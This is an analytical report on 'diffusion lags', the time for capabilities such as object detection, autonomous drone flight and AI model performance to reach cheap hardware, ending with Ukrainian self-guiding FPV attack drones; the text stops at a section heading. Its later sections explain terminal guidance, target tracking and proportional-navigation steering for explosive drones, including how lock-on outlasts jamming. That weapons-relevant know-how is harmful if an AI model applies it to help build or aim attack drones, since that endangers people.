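# How quickly frontier capabilities reach cheap civilian and military hardware

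## What is a diffusion lag, and how is it measured?

A diffusion lag is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and the point when it becomes cheap and common. Such capabilities include drones that steer themselves to a target, software that recognises faces and vehicles, and AI models that break into computer systems. The first working version tends to come from a well-funded laboratory or a large army. Competitors, enemies and armed groups get it later, and eventually hobbyists may too. Governments care about the lag because it is roughly how long they have to stop the capability from spreading further or to prepare for its spread.

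A diffusion lag is the time from the first demonstration of a capability level to a stated later event. A capability level is a fixed standard of performance, such as hitting a moving vehicle without a pilot or solving a given set of hacking tasks. The frontier is the best performance anyone has shown by a given date, so it moves over time. A lag quoted without both its start and end points is close to useless. Two people can give very different lags for the same technology without either making a factual mistake, because one started counting at a laboratory demonstration and the other at the first sale.

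The nonproliferation window is the period in which few enough actors hold a dangerous capability that governments or developers can still restrict access to it. For AI models, how long the window lasts depends heavily on how developers release them. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set by training. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through the developer's service. Publishing the parameters can close the window almost immediately because nobody can recall the copies. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. If the parameters stay private, the window closes gradually. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controlling how AI systems spread becomes less feasible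 as the number of developers grows.

### Where to stop the clock

The earliest end point of a diffusion lag is usually when a rival laboratory, company or army reproduces the result, often at similar cost. The next is the first use outside trials, in a battle, a crime or a paying job. After that, someone sells the capability cheaply. The last is when armed groups or private individuals have it and can use it.

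Having a technology is different from being able to use it. According to Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the technology of aircraft carriers spread differently from the practice of carrier warfare after the Second World War. Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires, and most naval powers found carriers too demanding on both counts. Submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers, were far more popular. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted suicide bombing, even though it needs little money, which Horowitz attributes to how much they would have had to change internally.

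A hypothetical case shows how far apart the possible end points of a diffusion lag can be. In January 2030, a government laboratory demonstrates a pilotless drone that follows and hits a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour in eight out of ten attempts. Each drone costs $400,000. A foreign company achieves the same result in July 2031. An army uses such drones in a war in January 2033. Two years later, a manufacturer releases a $500 guidance kit with the same capability, and in July 2036 an armed group destroys a truck with one.

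| Event that stops the clock | Date | Lag from January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival matches the result | July 2031 | 1.5 years |
| First use in war | January 2033 | 3 years |
| Sale at $500 | January 2035 | 5 years |
| Use by an armed group | July 2036 | 6.5 years |

All four numbers are correct, so people could cite the same drone to argue that export controls are hopeless, using the lag of a year and a half, or that there is plenty of time, using the lag of six and a half years. The $500 threshold is also a choice. If the first kit under $5,000 had come out in 2034, the lag measured to that date would have been up to a year shorter.

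The order can also vary. A militia can capture a weapon, or a spy can steal a file, long before the technology is sold in shops. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, rival companies, armies and private individuals all get access on the same day, though they still need hardware that can run the model.

### A fixed level and a moving frontier

The cost of training the very best model climbs every year, but once a developer has reached some level of performance, the cost of reaching it again drops steeply. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used this difference to separate frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know who might build the most advanced system can watch a handful of very expensive projects, but one worried about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help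 a novice attack a power grid, has more people to watch every year.

Toner's comparison is with an imaginary nuclear technology in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first keep track of large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. (Her conclusion is that the gap between the frontier and widely available models, which she calls an adaptation buffer, is best spent on building defences.)

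Most dangerous capabilities are of the fixed kind, since a better drone elsewhere doesn't make a truck harder to destroy. Defences can change the level worth tracking, though, because the old drone no longer destroys trucks once armies fit them with jammers.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models an AI system's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* its developer spends on training compute, *p* = *f*(*i*). As chips get cheaper and training methods less wasteful, *f* rises. The money needed to reach a given performance then falls, so more actors can afford it (the access effect), and the performance that a given budget buys rises (the performance effect). Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied them to the amount of training data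 instead of money.

Suppose a capability appears once performance passes a certain threshold. The biggest spender reaches the threshold first. After more improvement, a mid-sized company reaches it on a smaller budget, and eventually an individual does, by which time the biggest spender is far above it. Pilz and colleagues collect prices that show both the falling cost of matching earlier performance and the rising spending of the leaders. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computation in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of that. In 2023 OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4, reportedly cost up to $100 million.

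The simple version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and actors can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop each assumption in turn, which does not always help the actors who are behind. Large companies have raised their budgets faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. Open-weight release narrows it, because recipients pay nothing for training.

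Performance can also hit a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost no room to improve and everyone else catches up. Some weapons may be similar. If a guidance kit already hits its target nine times out of ten, a better kit can add little, and the leader's advantage shrinks to almost nothing even if its research budget keeps growing.

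### A gap in time and a gap in score

How far a follower is behind the leader can be measured in time, as how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, or in performance, as how much better the leader is now. In another invented case, the leading model solves 40 tasks on a test of 100 hacking tasks in January 2030 and improves by one task a month, so it solves 52 in January 2031. A second developer's model reaches 40 that month, so the second developer is twelve months and twelve tasks behind.

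If the leader instead improves by three tasks a month, it solves 76 tasks by January 2031, when the follower again reaches 40. The time gap is still twelve months, but the score gap is three times as large. If the slower leader stalls at 52 tasks for all of 2031 while the follower reaches 46 by January 2032, the score gap halves from twelve tasks to six. The time gap, however, grows to eighteen months, because the leader first solved 46 tasks in July 2030.

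Anyone who fears what a model can do once it completes 40 tasks needs to know the gap in time. The gap in score matters more to a defender who hopes the best model will find flaws that weaker models in criminal hands would miss. *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (Sicherl, 2011) gives the general statistical form of the time gap, which is the difference between the times at which two series reach the same level.

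*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an AI model's lag as the time between the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well and the model's own release. In data from 17 June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a composite index of hard tests, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at that point scored 60.

A gap in benchmark scores converts only roughly into a gap in time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the frontier on this index. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which implies a lag of just under seven months. Measured directly, the lag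 was four months.

Part of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This is a generous test, and requiring the open model to have the strictly higher score gives a lag of six months on the same data. The period and the choice of tests matter as much. Across different periods and tests, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, gives lags of three, four, six to seven and about seven months.

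A measured gap can be dated to when it starts or when it ends. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open model does. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1, which reached several of the same scores, on 20 January 2025. That gap of 4.3 months could be assigned to either September or January.

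The analysis assigns the gap to January, the date of the open model, because many recent closed-model scores have no open match yet and so have no gap to count. If each gap were dated by the closed model, recent months would contain only the scores that open models had matched quickly, and the gap would seem to be shrinking even when it was not. The drawback of using the open model's date is that the figure measures how long closed models held a lead that has just ended. Anyone planning around a capability first shown last week has to assume that the new lead will last about as long as the old ones.

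### What throws the measurements off

Developers often demonstrate a capability privately before they show it in public. Armies have reasons to hide new weapons, and leading AI companies do not always release their most capable models, which Epoch AI attributes to safety, commerce and competition. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too small because of this. If the laboratory in the drone example had flown its aircraft in secret in January 2028, every lag in the table would be two years too short. Secrecy can also make a measured lag too long, because a copy that an enemy fields in secret isn't counted until someone notices it.

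Demonstrations under ideal conditions cause a different error: they make diffusion look slower than it was. Suppose the laboratory's drone hit its cars on a flat, empty range in good light, with no jamming. Hitting a vehicle at the edge of a wood, in rain, against an opponent who is trying to prevent it, is harder. Some of the three years between the demonstration and the war then went into developing that harder capability, not into diffusion. Including the conditions in the capability level, and measuring the lag from when someone first meets them, avoids this error.

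AI benchmarks can also distort the measured lag between closed and open models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail by nearly twice as long on tests with private questions as on tests with public ones, probably because some developers tune their models to the public questions. Inflated public scores make the lag look shorter than it is. The test set-up also affects results. One criticism, made in the newsletter Interconnects, is that standard coding evaluations give every model the same basic tools and a fixed limit on text, while developers train their models inside much richer software. Chance can make the lag look longer, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a slightly lucky run. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early.

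The hardest error to see comes from counting only the things that did spread, which researchers who study how innovations travel call pro-innovation bias. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) measured it in agreements between American states. Of 43 such agreements open to the whole country, 20 had ten or fewer members. The team ran the same analysis on the 19 agreements that at least 20 states had joined, the sort of sample most studies use, and on all 43. Compared with the full set, the popular agreements alone made the influence of neighbouring states look more than twice as strong, the effect of an agreement's complexity more than four times as large, and the number of earlier adopters only about half as important.

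The same arithmetic applies to weapons, though they differ greatly from interstate agreements, and Karch and colleagues are cautious about extending their results even to ordinary state laws. A capability that never spread has no end date, so it has no measurable lag and drops out of the average. An average over the famous cases will therefore be too short as a forecast for the next one. A better list would include capabilities that have not yet spread, with entries such as "at least twenty years so far".

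## How long did machine perception take to reach cheap devices?

Machine perception is software that finds and identifies things in data from a camera or other sensor. Its spread is easier to date than that of most weapons because researchers publish their results and manufacturers publish their prices.

### Recognising objects

In October 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The Toronto team had trained it for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards, which sold for around $500 each, so rivals could copy the result cheaply. Running such a network on a small, battery-powered device was the hard part.

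A drone or a security camera has to locate objects as well as name them, many times a second. Early neural detectors ran a network separately on about 2,000 patches of each image, and one of the best took 47 seconds per image. In June 2015 the detector YOLO ("you only look once") replaced this with a single pass over the whole image. It processed 45 images a second on NVIDIA's $999 Titan X graphics card, which is fast enough for live video. But the card draws up to 250 watts and needs a desktop computer.

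Google published MobileNet, a family of networks for phones, in April 2017. In March 2019 NVIDIA announced the Jetson Nano, a $99 computer board that runs on 5 to 10 watts. In NVIDIA's own tests, the board ran a MobileNet-based detector at 39 images a second. The announcement came almost six and a half years after AlexNet and less than four years after YOLO.

NVIDIA had sold a similar board for $192 since 2014, so machine perception needed smaller networks as well as cheap hardware.

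### Why a smaller network is less accurate

An image network passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters, usually three pixels by three, across its input and produces a set of maps, called channels, that show where particular patterns occur. If a layer takes in *M* channels and puts out *N*, a standard layer with filters of that size needs 3 × 3 × *M* × *N* multiplications at every position. MobileNet instead filters each channel on its own, which takes 3 × 3 × *M* multiplications, and then mixes the channels, which takes *M* × *N*. With 256 channels in and out, this reduces the multiplications at each position from 589,824 to 67,840, almost nine times fewer.

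Splitting the filters reduces computation but loses some accuracy. A standard filter can respond to a pattern that spans several channels and several neighbouring pixels at once, while the split version treats each channel separately before mixing them, so it cannot represent some combinations. In Google's tests, the split network's first guess was right on 70.6% of ImageNet pictures, against 71.7% for the same network with standard filters. Reducing the split network to a quarter of its channels cut the multiplications per image from 569 million to 41 million, but its accuracy fell to 50.6% because it had too few patterns left to tell similar things apart.

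A small network is less accurate than the best large network of its own day, but it can beat a large one from a few years earlier. A version of MobileNet with half the channels scored 63.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with AlexNet's 57.2%, and used about a fifth as much arithmetic.

Designers can also save computation by feeding the network a smaller image, but distant objects may then shrink to a few pixels. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this on a racing drone built at Delft University of Technology. The drone's camera takes images of 820 by 616 pixels, but the network that finds the race gates accepts only 384 by 384. Shrinking the whole image to that size loses the far gates, so the software predicts where the next gates will appear and crops the image around them, which finds 36% more gate corners.

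The Delft drone's networks can be this small because each has one narrow task. One only has to find square gates, which takes far fewer patterns than recognising a thousand kinds of object. The second sets the motor speeds. It has three layers of 64 neurons and runs 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller, an ordinary microcontroller. Steering a weapon onto a vehicle that a person has already picked out is also a narrow task, so how early a capability reaches cheap hardware depends a good deal on how narrowly it is defined.

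### How a drone works out where it is

To make use of recognising a gate or a tree, a drone must also know how it is moving. Most small drones rely on satellite navigation or a pilot, and lose the satellite signal indoors or under jamming. The alternative is to combine a camera with motion sensors, a method called visual-inertial odometry. *Experiments in Fast, Autonomous, GPS-Denied Quadrotor Flight* (Mohta, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a University of Pennsylvania drone that uses this method.

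The motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation 200 times a second. Adding up the accelerations gives speed, and adding up the speeds gives position. But a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration puts the position off by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.05 metres per second squared, half a per cent of gravity, puts it off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

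The correction comes from the cameras. Forty times a second, the software picks out small high-contrast spots, such as the corner of a window, finds the same spots in the next image and throws out matches that don't fit the others. When the drone moves left, the spots shift right, the near ones more than the far ones, and the software calculates how the drone moved and turned from many such shifts. A single camera can't determine the scale of the movement, because a short flight past something close looks the same as a long flight past something far away. The Pennsylvania drone gets the scale from two cameras a known distance apart. A drone with one camera has to get it from its accelerometer or from an object of known size.

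A filter then combines the two. It uses the motion sensors to predict where each spot should appear, compares the prediction with the image, and corrects its estimate of position and speed, weighting each measurement by its estimated reliability. Some drift remains because each correction is relative to recent images. The Pennsylvania team added a downward-facing laser to stop the height estimate from drifting. Racing drones carry a map of the gates, so they can correct their position whenever they recognise one. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), by another team in the Abu Dhabi contest, also addresses drift.

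Hard manoeuvres can make this scheme fail in ways that gentle test flights don't reveal. On the Delft drone, vibration and sharp turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, and the false readings caused several crashes. The team fixed this by having the software substitute a calculated acceleration whenever the sensor's reading differed too much from the prediction of a model of the drone.

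### From a military programme to a $200 camera drone

DARPA, the US military's research agency, opened its Fast Lightweight Autonomy programme to bids in December 2014. In the announcement, DARPA (2014) asked for drones that could fit through an open window and fly at 20 metres per second through cluttered rooms without a pilot or GPS. The drones also had to cover up to a kilometre in a ten-minute mission while using 20 watts for computing, according to *Threading the Needle* (2025), an account of the programme's tests.

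In February 2016, DARPA's *FLA Program Takes Flight* (2016) reported that the first test flights had reached 20 metres per second in a cluttered hangar. By June 2017 the drones had to fly through a wood, find the open door of a dark hangar, locate a red barrel inside and return. DARPA's *Smart Quadcopters Find their Way without Human Help or GPS* (2017) reports that some drones got lost and hovered before they abandoned the mission and flew home, and others hit trees. In each session at least one team completed the mission.

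The programme required cheap motion sensors and off-the-shelf quadcopters. The Pennsylvania drone used a frame and motors from the Chinese company DJI and an Intel mini-computer. It also carried a scanning laser, because the team judged that mapping obstacles by camera was either too inaccurate or too demanding for a small computer without a graphics processor. DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) reports that in the second phase, a year later, a team from MIT and Draper Laboratory did as much as it could with a single camera, while the Pennsylvania team more than halved its drone's weight and ran everything on one low-power commercial processor.

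DJI launched the Phantom 4, a consumer drone, for $1,399 in March 2016, weeks after the first DARPA flights. Users could tap a person on a phone screen and the drone would follow, and two forward-facing sensors let it steer around obstacles or stop (DJI, 2016). A dedicated vision chip, the Movidius Myriad 2, processed the images (Vision Systems Design, *Movidius partners with DJI on sense and avoid Phantom 4 drone*). DJI still expected a person to be flying, which was sensible because the drone had only forward sensors.

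In February 2018 Skydio, a Californian start-up whose founders had worked on fast autonomous flight at MIT, began selling the R1, a drone that flew without a pilot. MIT Technology Review's *Drones that dodge obstacles without guidance can pursue you like paparazzi* (2018) gives its price as $2,499. Twelve navigation cameras covered every direction and fed an NVIDIA Jetson TX1, a computer module for robots. The R1 could follow a runner or cyclist through trees with no map. But IEEE Spectrum's *Skydio Demonstrates Incredible Obstacle-Dodging Full Autonomy With New R1 Consumer Drone* reports that the company admitted the drone could miss power lines, large sheets of glass, most things under an inch thick and anything moving towards it.

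The Skydio 2 followed in October 2019 at $999, with six sharper cameras instead of its predecessor's thirteen, according to Engadget's *Skydio's next self-flying drone is ready to take on DJI* (2019). NVIDIA's *Inception Spotlight* reports that the drone's newer processor ran nine neural networks and could track ten objects at 36 miles per hour.

DJI's Spark brought person-following to $499 in May 2017. The price took another seven years to fall to $199, with the 135-gram DJI Neo (PetaPixel, *DJI's Tiny $199 Neo Selfie Drone Is Its Impressive Response to HoverAir*, 2024). The Neo had no obstacle sensors. DJI announced its successor, the Neo 2, in November 2025 (DJI, 2025). The new model weighs 151 grams and senses obstacles in every direction. It starts at €239 in Europe (Camera Jabber, *DJI Neo 2 price, specifications and release date announced*) and about $211 in China (Kollat, *DJI Neo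 2 makes big camera and safety leaps*).

Drones on this list that share a feature can differ a lot in ability. The Neo 2 follows a cyclist at up to 12 metres per second, well short of DARPA's 20, and it is designed to keep one person in view rather than search a dark hangar for a barrel.

### Racing against people

Races give a cleaner standard because the opponent is a person on the same course. Autonomous drone racing began in 2016 with a contest at a robotics conference, where the top speed was 0.6 metres per second, slower than walking. By 2019 the winner of a $1 million contest sponsored by Lockheed Martin averaged 6.8 metres per second. People were still faster. Gabriel Kocher, a professional pilot, flew that course by hand in six seconds, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023).

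Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots. The races took place in 2022, though they are often dated to 2023, when the paper came out. Swift flew at up to about 22 metres per second using its own cameras and computer. Its developers had trained part of its software with a motion-capture system, which tracks a drone from outside, so the result depended on a well-equipped hall.

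At the Abu Dhabi contest of 11 and 12 April 2025, each drone relied on one forward camera and a motion sensor, and the organisers did not let teams measure the track precisely. The Delft drone weighed 966 grams and carried an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a module that costs several hundred dollars. It reached 28 metres per second, completed two laps in under 17 seconds at its fastest, and eliminated three former world champions in a row.

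The official results list no finishing time for any of the drone's three human opponents in those heats, or for the drone in the final, so finishing mattered as much as speed. One of the beaten champions later finished a heat in 19.71 seconds. The drone was not very reliable either, since the version that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights.

The next season, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat another team's autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The Malaysian news agency Bernama reports that the deciding race ended when the drone hit a gate and did not recover. So autonomous drones can match champion pilots on a known course, but they don't win every time.

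*Science Robotics* did not publish the details of the Delft win until October 2026, eighteen months after the race (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*). By then the skills were already spreading. *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* (Brejlová) follows a Czech team into the top ten of an American contest that drew thousands of teams, all using identical drones with one camera and no GPS or laser scanner.

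### Thermal cameras

The sensor limited how soon cheap devices could see in the dark. A thermal camera forms its image from heat, so people and running engines stand out at night. Honeywell developed a version that needs no cooling, an array of tiny heat-sensitive resistors, under classified US military contracts that began around 1980. The government declassified the technology in 1992. In 2014, FLIR began selling a $349 thermal camera that clipped onto an iPhone and had a thermal sensor of just 80 by 60 pixels. The same year, its rival Seek Thermal offered a thermal camera with 206 by 156 pixels for $199. These products arrived 22 years after declassification and more than 30 years after Honeywell's work began.

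Physics explains much of the delay. Warm bodies radiate mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, around twenty times longer than visible light, and making pixels much smaller than the wavelength adds little detail. Thermal pixels are still about 12 micrometres wide, while phone camera pixels are about one, so a thermal chip needs over a hundred times the area for the same number of pixels. The chip also has to sit in a vacuum, and its lens has to be made of germanium or a similar material because ordinary glass blocks heat radiation. Phone sales, meanwhile, spread the cost of ordinary camera chips over billions of units.

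Better software cannot recover detail that the sensor never captured. Developers can retrain a detector on thermal images fairly quickly, so when cheap drones could find people at night depended mainly on the price of thermal cameras.

### Models that reason about images

AI has long been able to identify a chair leg, but working out which step of a manual first uses it is a newer capability. Epoch AI built a test of this after its staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled the parts and gave AI models the instructions. A model has to match each part, often an odd-shaped panel or one of several similar screws, to a line drawing.

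Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the resulting benchmark rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and that open-weight models were about seven months behind. The test has only 60 photos, from three furniture builds. If each photo counted as one question, chance alone could move a score of 80% by about five points either way. The best score rose roughly five points a month, so an error of that size would shift the lag by about a month. The rise is far too large to be luck, but the lag could easily be six or eight months.

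A model that scores well on photographs may still be unable to follow the work as it happens. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about videos of people assembling furniture, such as when two parts were joined and which object is which later on, and finds gaps in the models' reasoning over time.

Seven months is also only the lag until anyone can download a model, not until it runs on a cheap device. The strongest open-weight models need server-class hardware, so they can't run on a $99 board or a 151-gram drone.

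The table below compares that lag with the others. Most of the drone rows start when the first product went on sale, because the underlying laboratory work has no single date. Those rows therefore understate the full lag. The table also leaves out anything that never spread.

| Capability level | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | AlexNet, October 2012 | MobileNet for phones, April 2017 | 4 years 6 months |
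| Naming objects in photographs | AlexNet, October 2012 | Jetson Nano board, $99, March 2019 | 6 years 5 months |
| Finding objects in live video | YOLO on a $999 card, June 2015 | Jetson Nano board, $99, March 2019 | 3 years 9 months |
| Flying among obstacles without a pilot | DARPA test flights, February 2016 | Skydio R1, $2,499, February 2018 | 2 years |
| Following a chosen person by camera | Phantom 4, $1,399, March 2016 | DJI Spark, $499, May 2017 | 1 year 2 months |
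| Following a chosen person by camera | Phantom 4, $1,399, March 2016 | DJI Neo, $199, September 2024 | 8 years 6 months |
| Following a person while sensing obstacles all round | Skydio R1, $2,499, February 2018 | Skydio 2, $999, October 2019 | 1 year 8 months |
| Following a person while sensing obstacles all round | Skydio R1, $2,499, February 2018 | DJI Neo 2, €239, November 2025 | 7 years 9 months |
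| Beating champion drone racers | Swift, with motion capture in training, 2022 | Delft drone, one camera and no outside tracking, April 2025 | About 3 years |
| Uncooled thermal imaging | Declassified, 1992 | FLIR phone camera, $349, 2014 | 22 years |
| Matching furniture parts to a manual | Best closed model | Best open-weight model, September 2026 | About 7 months |

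## How did self-guidance reach drones that cost a few hundred dollars?

By 2019 a $99 computer board could find objects in live video, and a $999 camera drone could follow a cyclist around obstacles. An attack drone with similar abilities at a similar price came about six years later, when the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy announced one for about $448 in September 2025. Once the pilot selects a moving vehicle, the drone steers itself to that vehicle.

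This last step is terminal guidance, automatic steering over the final stretch to a target that a person has chosen. Armies have had it for half a century. The American Maverick missile entered service in 1972 with a television camera in its nose. The aircraft's crew locked the cross-hairs on a tank, and the missile steered itself after launch. "The difference is the price," says Lorenz Meier, founder of the drone-computer company Auterion, in UAS Vision's *Kyiv’s Drone Suppliers Ramp Up Production of Cheap EW-Proof Computer-Guided Drones*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from November 2024.

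### Why pilots miss

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small drone, often carrying explosives, that a pilot flies using live video from its camera. Ukraine turned to these drones in 2023 because it was short of artillery shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Front-line operators told Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies that missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed about 10 to 15% of the time (*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, March 2025). Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time.

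Flying the drone is part of the difficulty. The pilot controls tilt, turn and throttle by hand, and the signal delay can reach two or three seconds. A truck at 80 kilometres an hour travels 44 to 67 metres in that time.

Jamming, which drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone, is a worse problem. Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment to cut the link within about 200 to 300 metres, and larger jammers with their own generators cover wide stretches of the front. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that jamming makes about 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach a target, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026).

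Even with no jammer nearby, hills and buildings can block the radio link, so a drone that dives behind one to reach a parked tank may lose contact with its pilot in the last seconds. Crews often relay the signal through a second drone, which needs its own operator.

### From the pilot's mark to the impact

Terminal guidance steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, where the link to the pilot is most likely to fail. The pilot still flies the drone to the area and searches for a target. To help with the search, the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, shows an enlarged picture in one corner of the pilot's screen. The screen also shows the signal-to-noise ratio. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch to a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jammed area.

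When the target is in view, the pilot marks it and hands over control. On the TFL-1, a module made by the Kyiv company The Fourth Law, the pilot does this by flicking one switch, and a red square appears around the target.

Software on the drone then has to find the same vehicle in every new frame. The simplest method, pixel lock, stores the small patch of image around the mark. When the next frame arrives, the software searches nearby for the patch that matches best, moves the mark there and updates the stored patch. It doesn't need to identify the object as a truck, so a very cheap processor can run it. However, the mark can slide onto the background, for example when the truck passes behind a tree. The TFL-1 therefore also runs a neural network that keeps redrawing the target's outline.

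Lock-on range depends largely on the camera. A wide lens that spreads 120 degrees across 720 pixels gives six pixels per degree. At 500 metres, a vehicle six metres long spans about 0.7 degrees, or four pixels. At 100 metres it spans about twenty. A tracker can follow a four-pixel target that a person has marked, but a network asked to identify that target has almost no detail to use. Developers can get more pixels on the target with a narrower lens or a sharper digital camera, at extra cost.

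The software then turns the mark's position in the picture into a direction and steers by it. A drone that always pointed straight at a crossing truck would end up chasing it from behind. Missile designers solved this decades ago with a rule called proportional navigation. If the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide, so the missile steers to stop that direction from changing. It accelerates sideways by *a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*, where *V* is the speed at which the distance shrinks, *ω* is how fast the direction to the target is turning and *N* is a constant, usually between three and five.

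If a truck crosses at 20 metres per second, 500 metres ahead of a drone closing at 30 metres per second, the direction to the truck turns at 20/500, or 0.04, radians per second. With *N* = 3, the drone has to accelerate sideways at 3.6 metres per second squared, about a third of gravity. If the drone did not correct its course until the truck was 50 metres away, the direction would be turning ten times as fast and the drone would need nearly four times gravity. A tired pilot with a delayed picture finds early, smooth corrections the hardest to make. Aeronaut.media reports that Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, has said the main difficulty for drones that intercept other drones is control and guidance, not detection.

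All of this runs on the drone, so the attack continues when jamming cuts the link. If the pilot locks on from 500 metres, the drone is still well outside the range of a jammer that reaches 300 metres, and at 25 metres per second it crosses that zone in twelve seconds. While the link survives, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak point or call off the attack, but neither is possible once the link is lost. In a test that WhoWhatWhy watched in 2025, the operator broke off just before the drone hit an old Lada, because the engineers needed the car for the next run.

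The drone usually hits the vehicle, but not always the right part of it. Operators told Bondar that they expect a strike within a "reasonable impact radius", which is enough to disable a tank but may not destroy it.

### From a faulty Russian drone to a Ukrainian price list

Russia and Ukraine had both been working on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Russia fielded it first, in the second half of that year, on the Lancet-3, a larger factory-built attack drone, but it worked badly. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Russia then apparently abandoned the feature.

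Ukraine demonstrated its own machine-vision drones in March 2024, but that summer the head of one Ukrainian manufacturer still complained that the guidance algorithms were too weak. By November, Vyriy was planning to build several thousand self-guiding drones, each with an off-the-shelf computer and a camera that cost about $15 apiece. Auterion was preparing to deliver tens of thousands of its Skynode computers, which are the size of a small fist and cost roughly as much as an Android phone.

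The Fourth Law, which Azhnyuk founded in 2023, developed the TFL-1. Before the war he ran Petcube, which makes a camera and laser pointer for playing with pets remotely. The Fourth Law's engineers spent nearly two years on the TFL-1, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. The module combines a camera and a small computer board, costs $50 to $100 and fits between the rails where an FPV drone's front camera normally sits.

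Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, a brigade commander, told dev.ua that his pilots had flown with the module since March 2025. That is probably only when his brigade started, since Bondar's study, published the same month, already describes the module as in serial production and in use at the front. In September 2025 Vyriy put it into one of the most common FPV drones for 18,500 hryvnias, about $448. Some reports, including *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025), give the price as $382, but the exchange rate in that article gives $448.

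By April 2026 more than 50 Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's systems. In July the company and TAF Industries, another large FPV manufacturer, certified a drone with the TFL-1 that can lock onto a target from 1,000 metres. Units could order it through the state's purchasing platforms. DroneXL reports that by then Ukrainian factories were fitting tens of thousands of drones a month with the company's modules.

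The lag depends heavily on the starting point. Vyriy reached the $448 price 53 years after the Maverick missile entered service, but eighteen months after Ukraine first demonstrated self-guidance on its own drones. Vyriy's first production run came only eight months after that demonstration.

The long wait for self-guidance on cheap drones ended quickly because most of the parts already existed. YOLO, a fast object detector from 2015, was free to download, and The Fourth Law built its image recognition on it. Other Ukrainian developers also retrained open-source models on combat footage, as Bondar told Breaking Defense in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. Ukraine's defence ministry collected and labelled that footage in one large dataset, which approved companies can train on without taking the data away. The companies also chose to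 train small models for particular cameras, drones or stretches of the front, as an early plan for a single all-purpose platform had proved slower and more expensive.

The module's job is even easier because the pilot chooses the target. It has to follow that target for perhaps twenty seconds, and it can miss the exact aim point by a metre without wasting the drone. The modules are cheap but take time to fit. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, needs several weeks to a month to adapt its soap-sized module to each new drone design.

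Horowitz argued that military innovations spread slowly when they require a lot of money or reorganisation. Terminal guidance requires little of either. Operators learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, and it reduces the need for skilled pilots, who take a long time to train.

### What each hit costs
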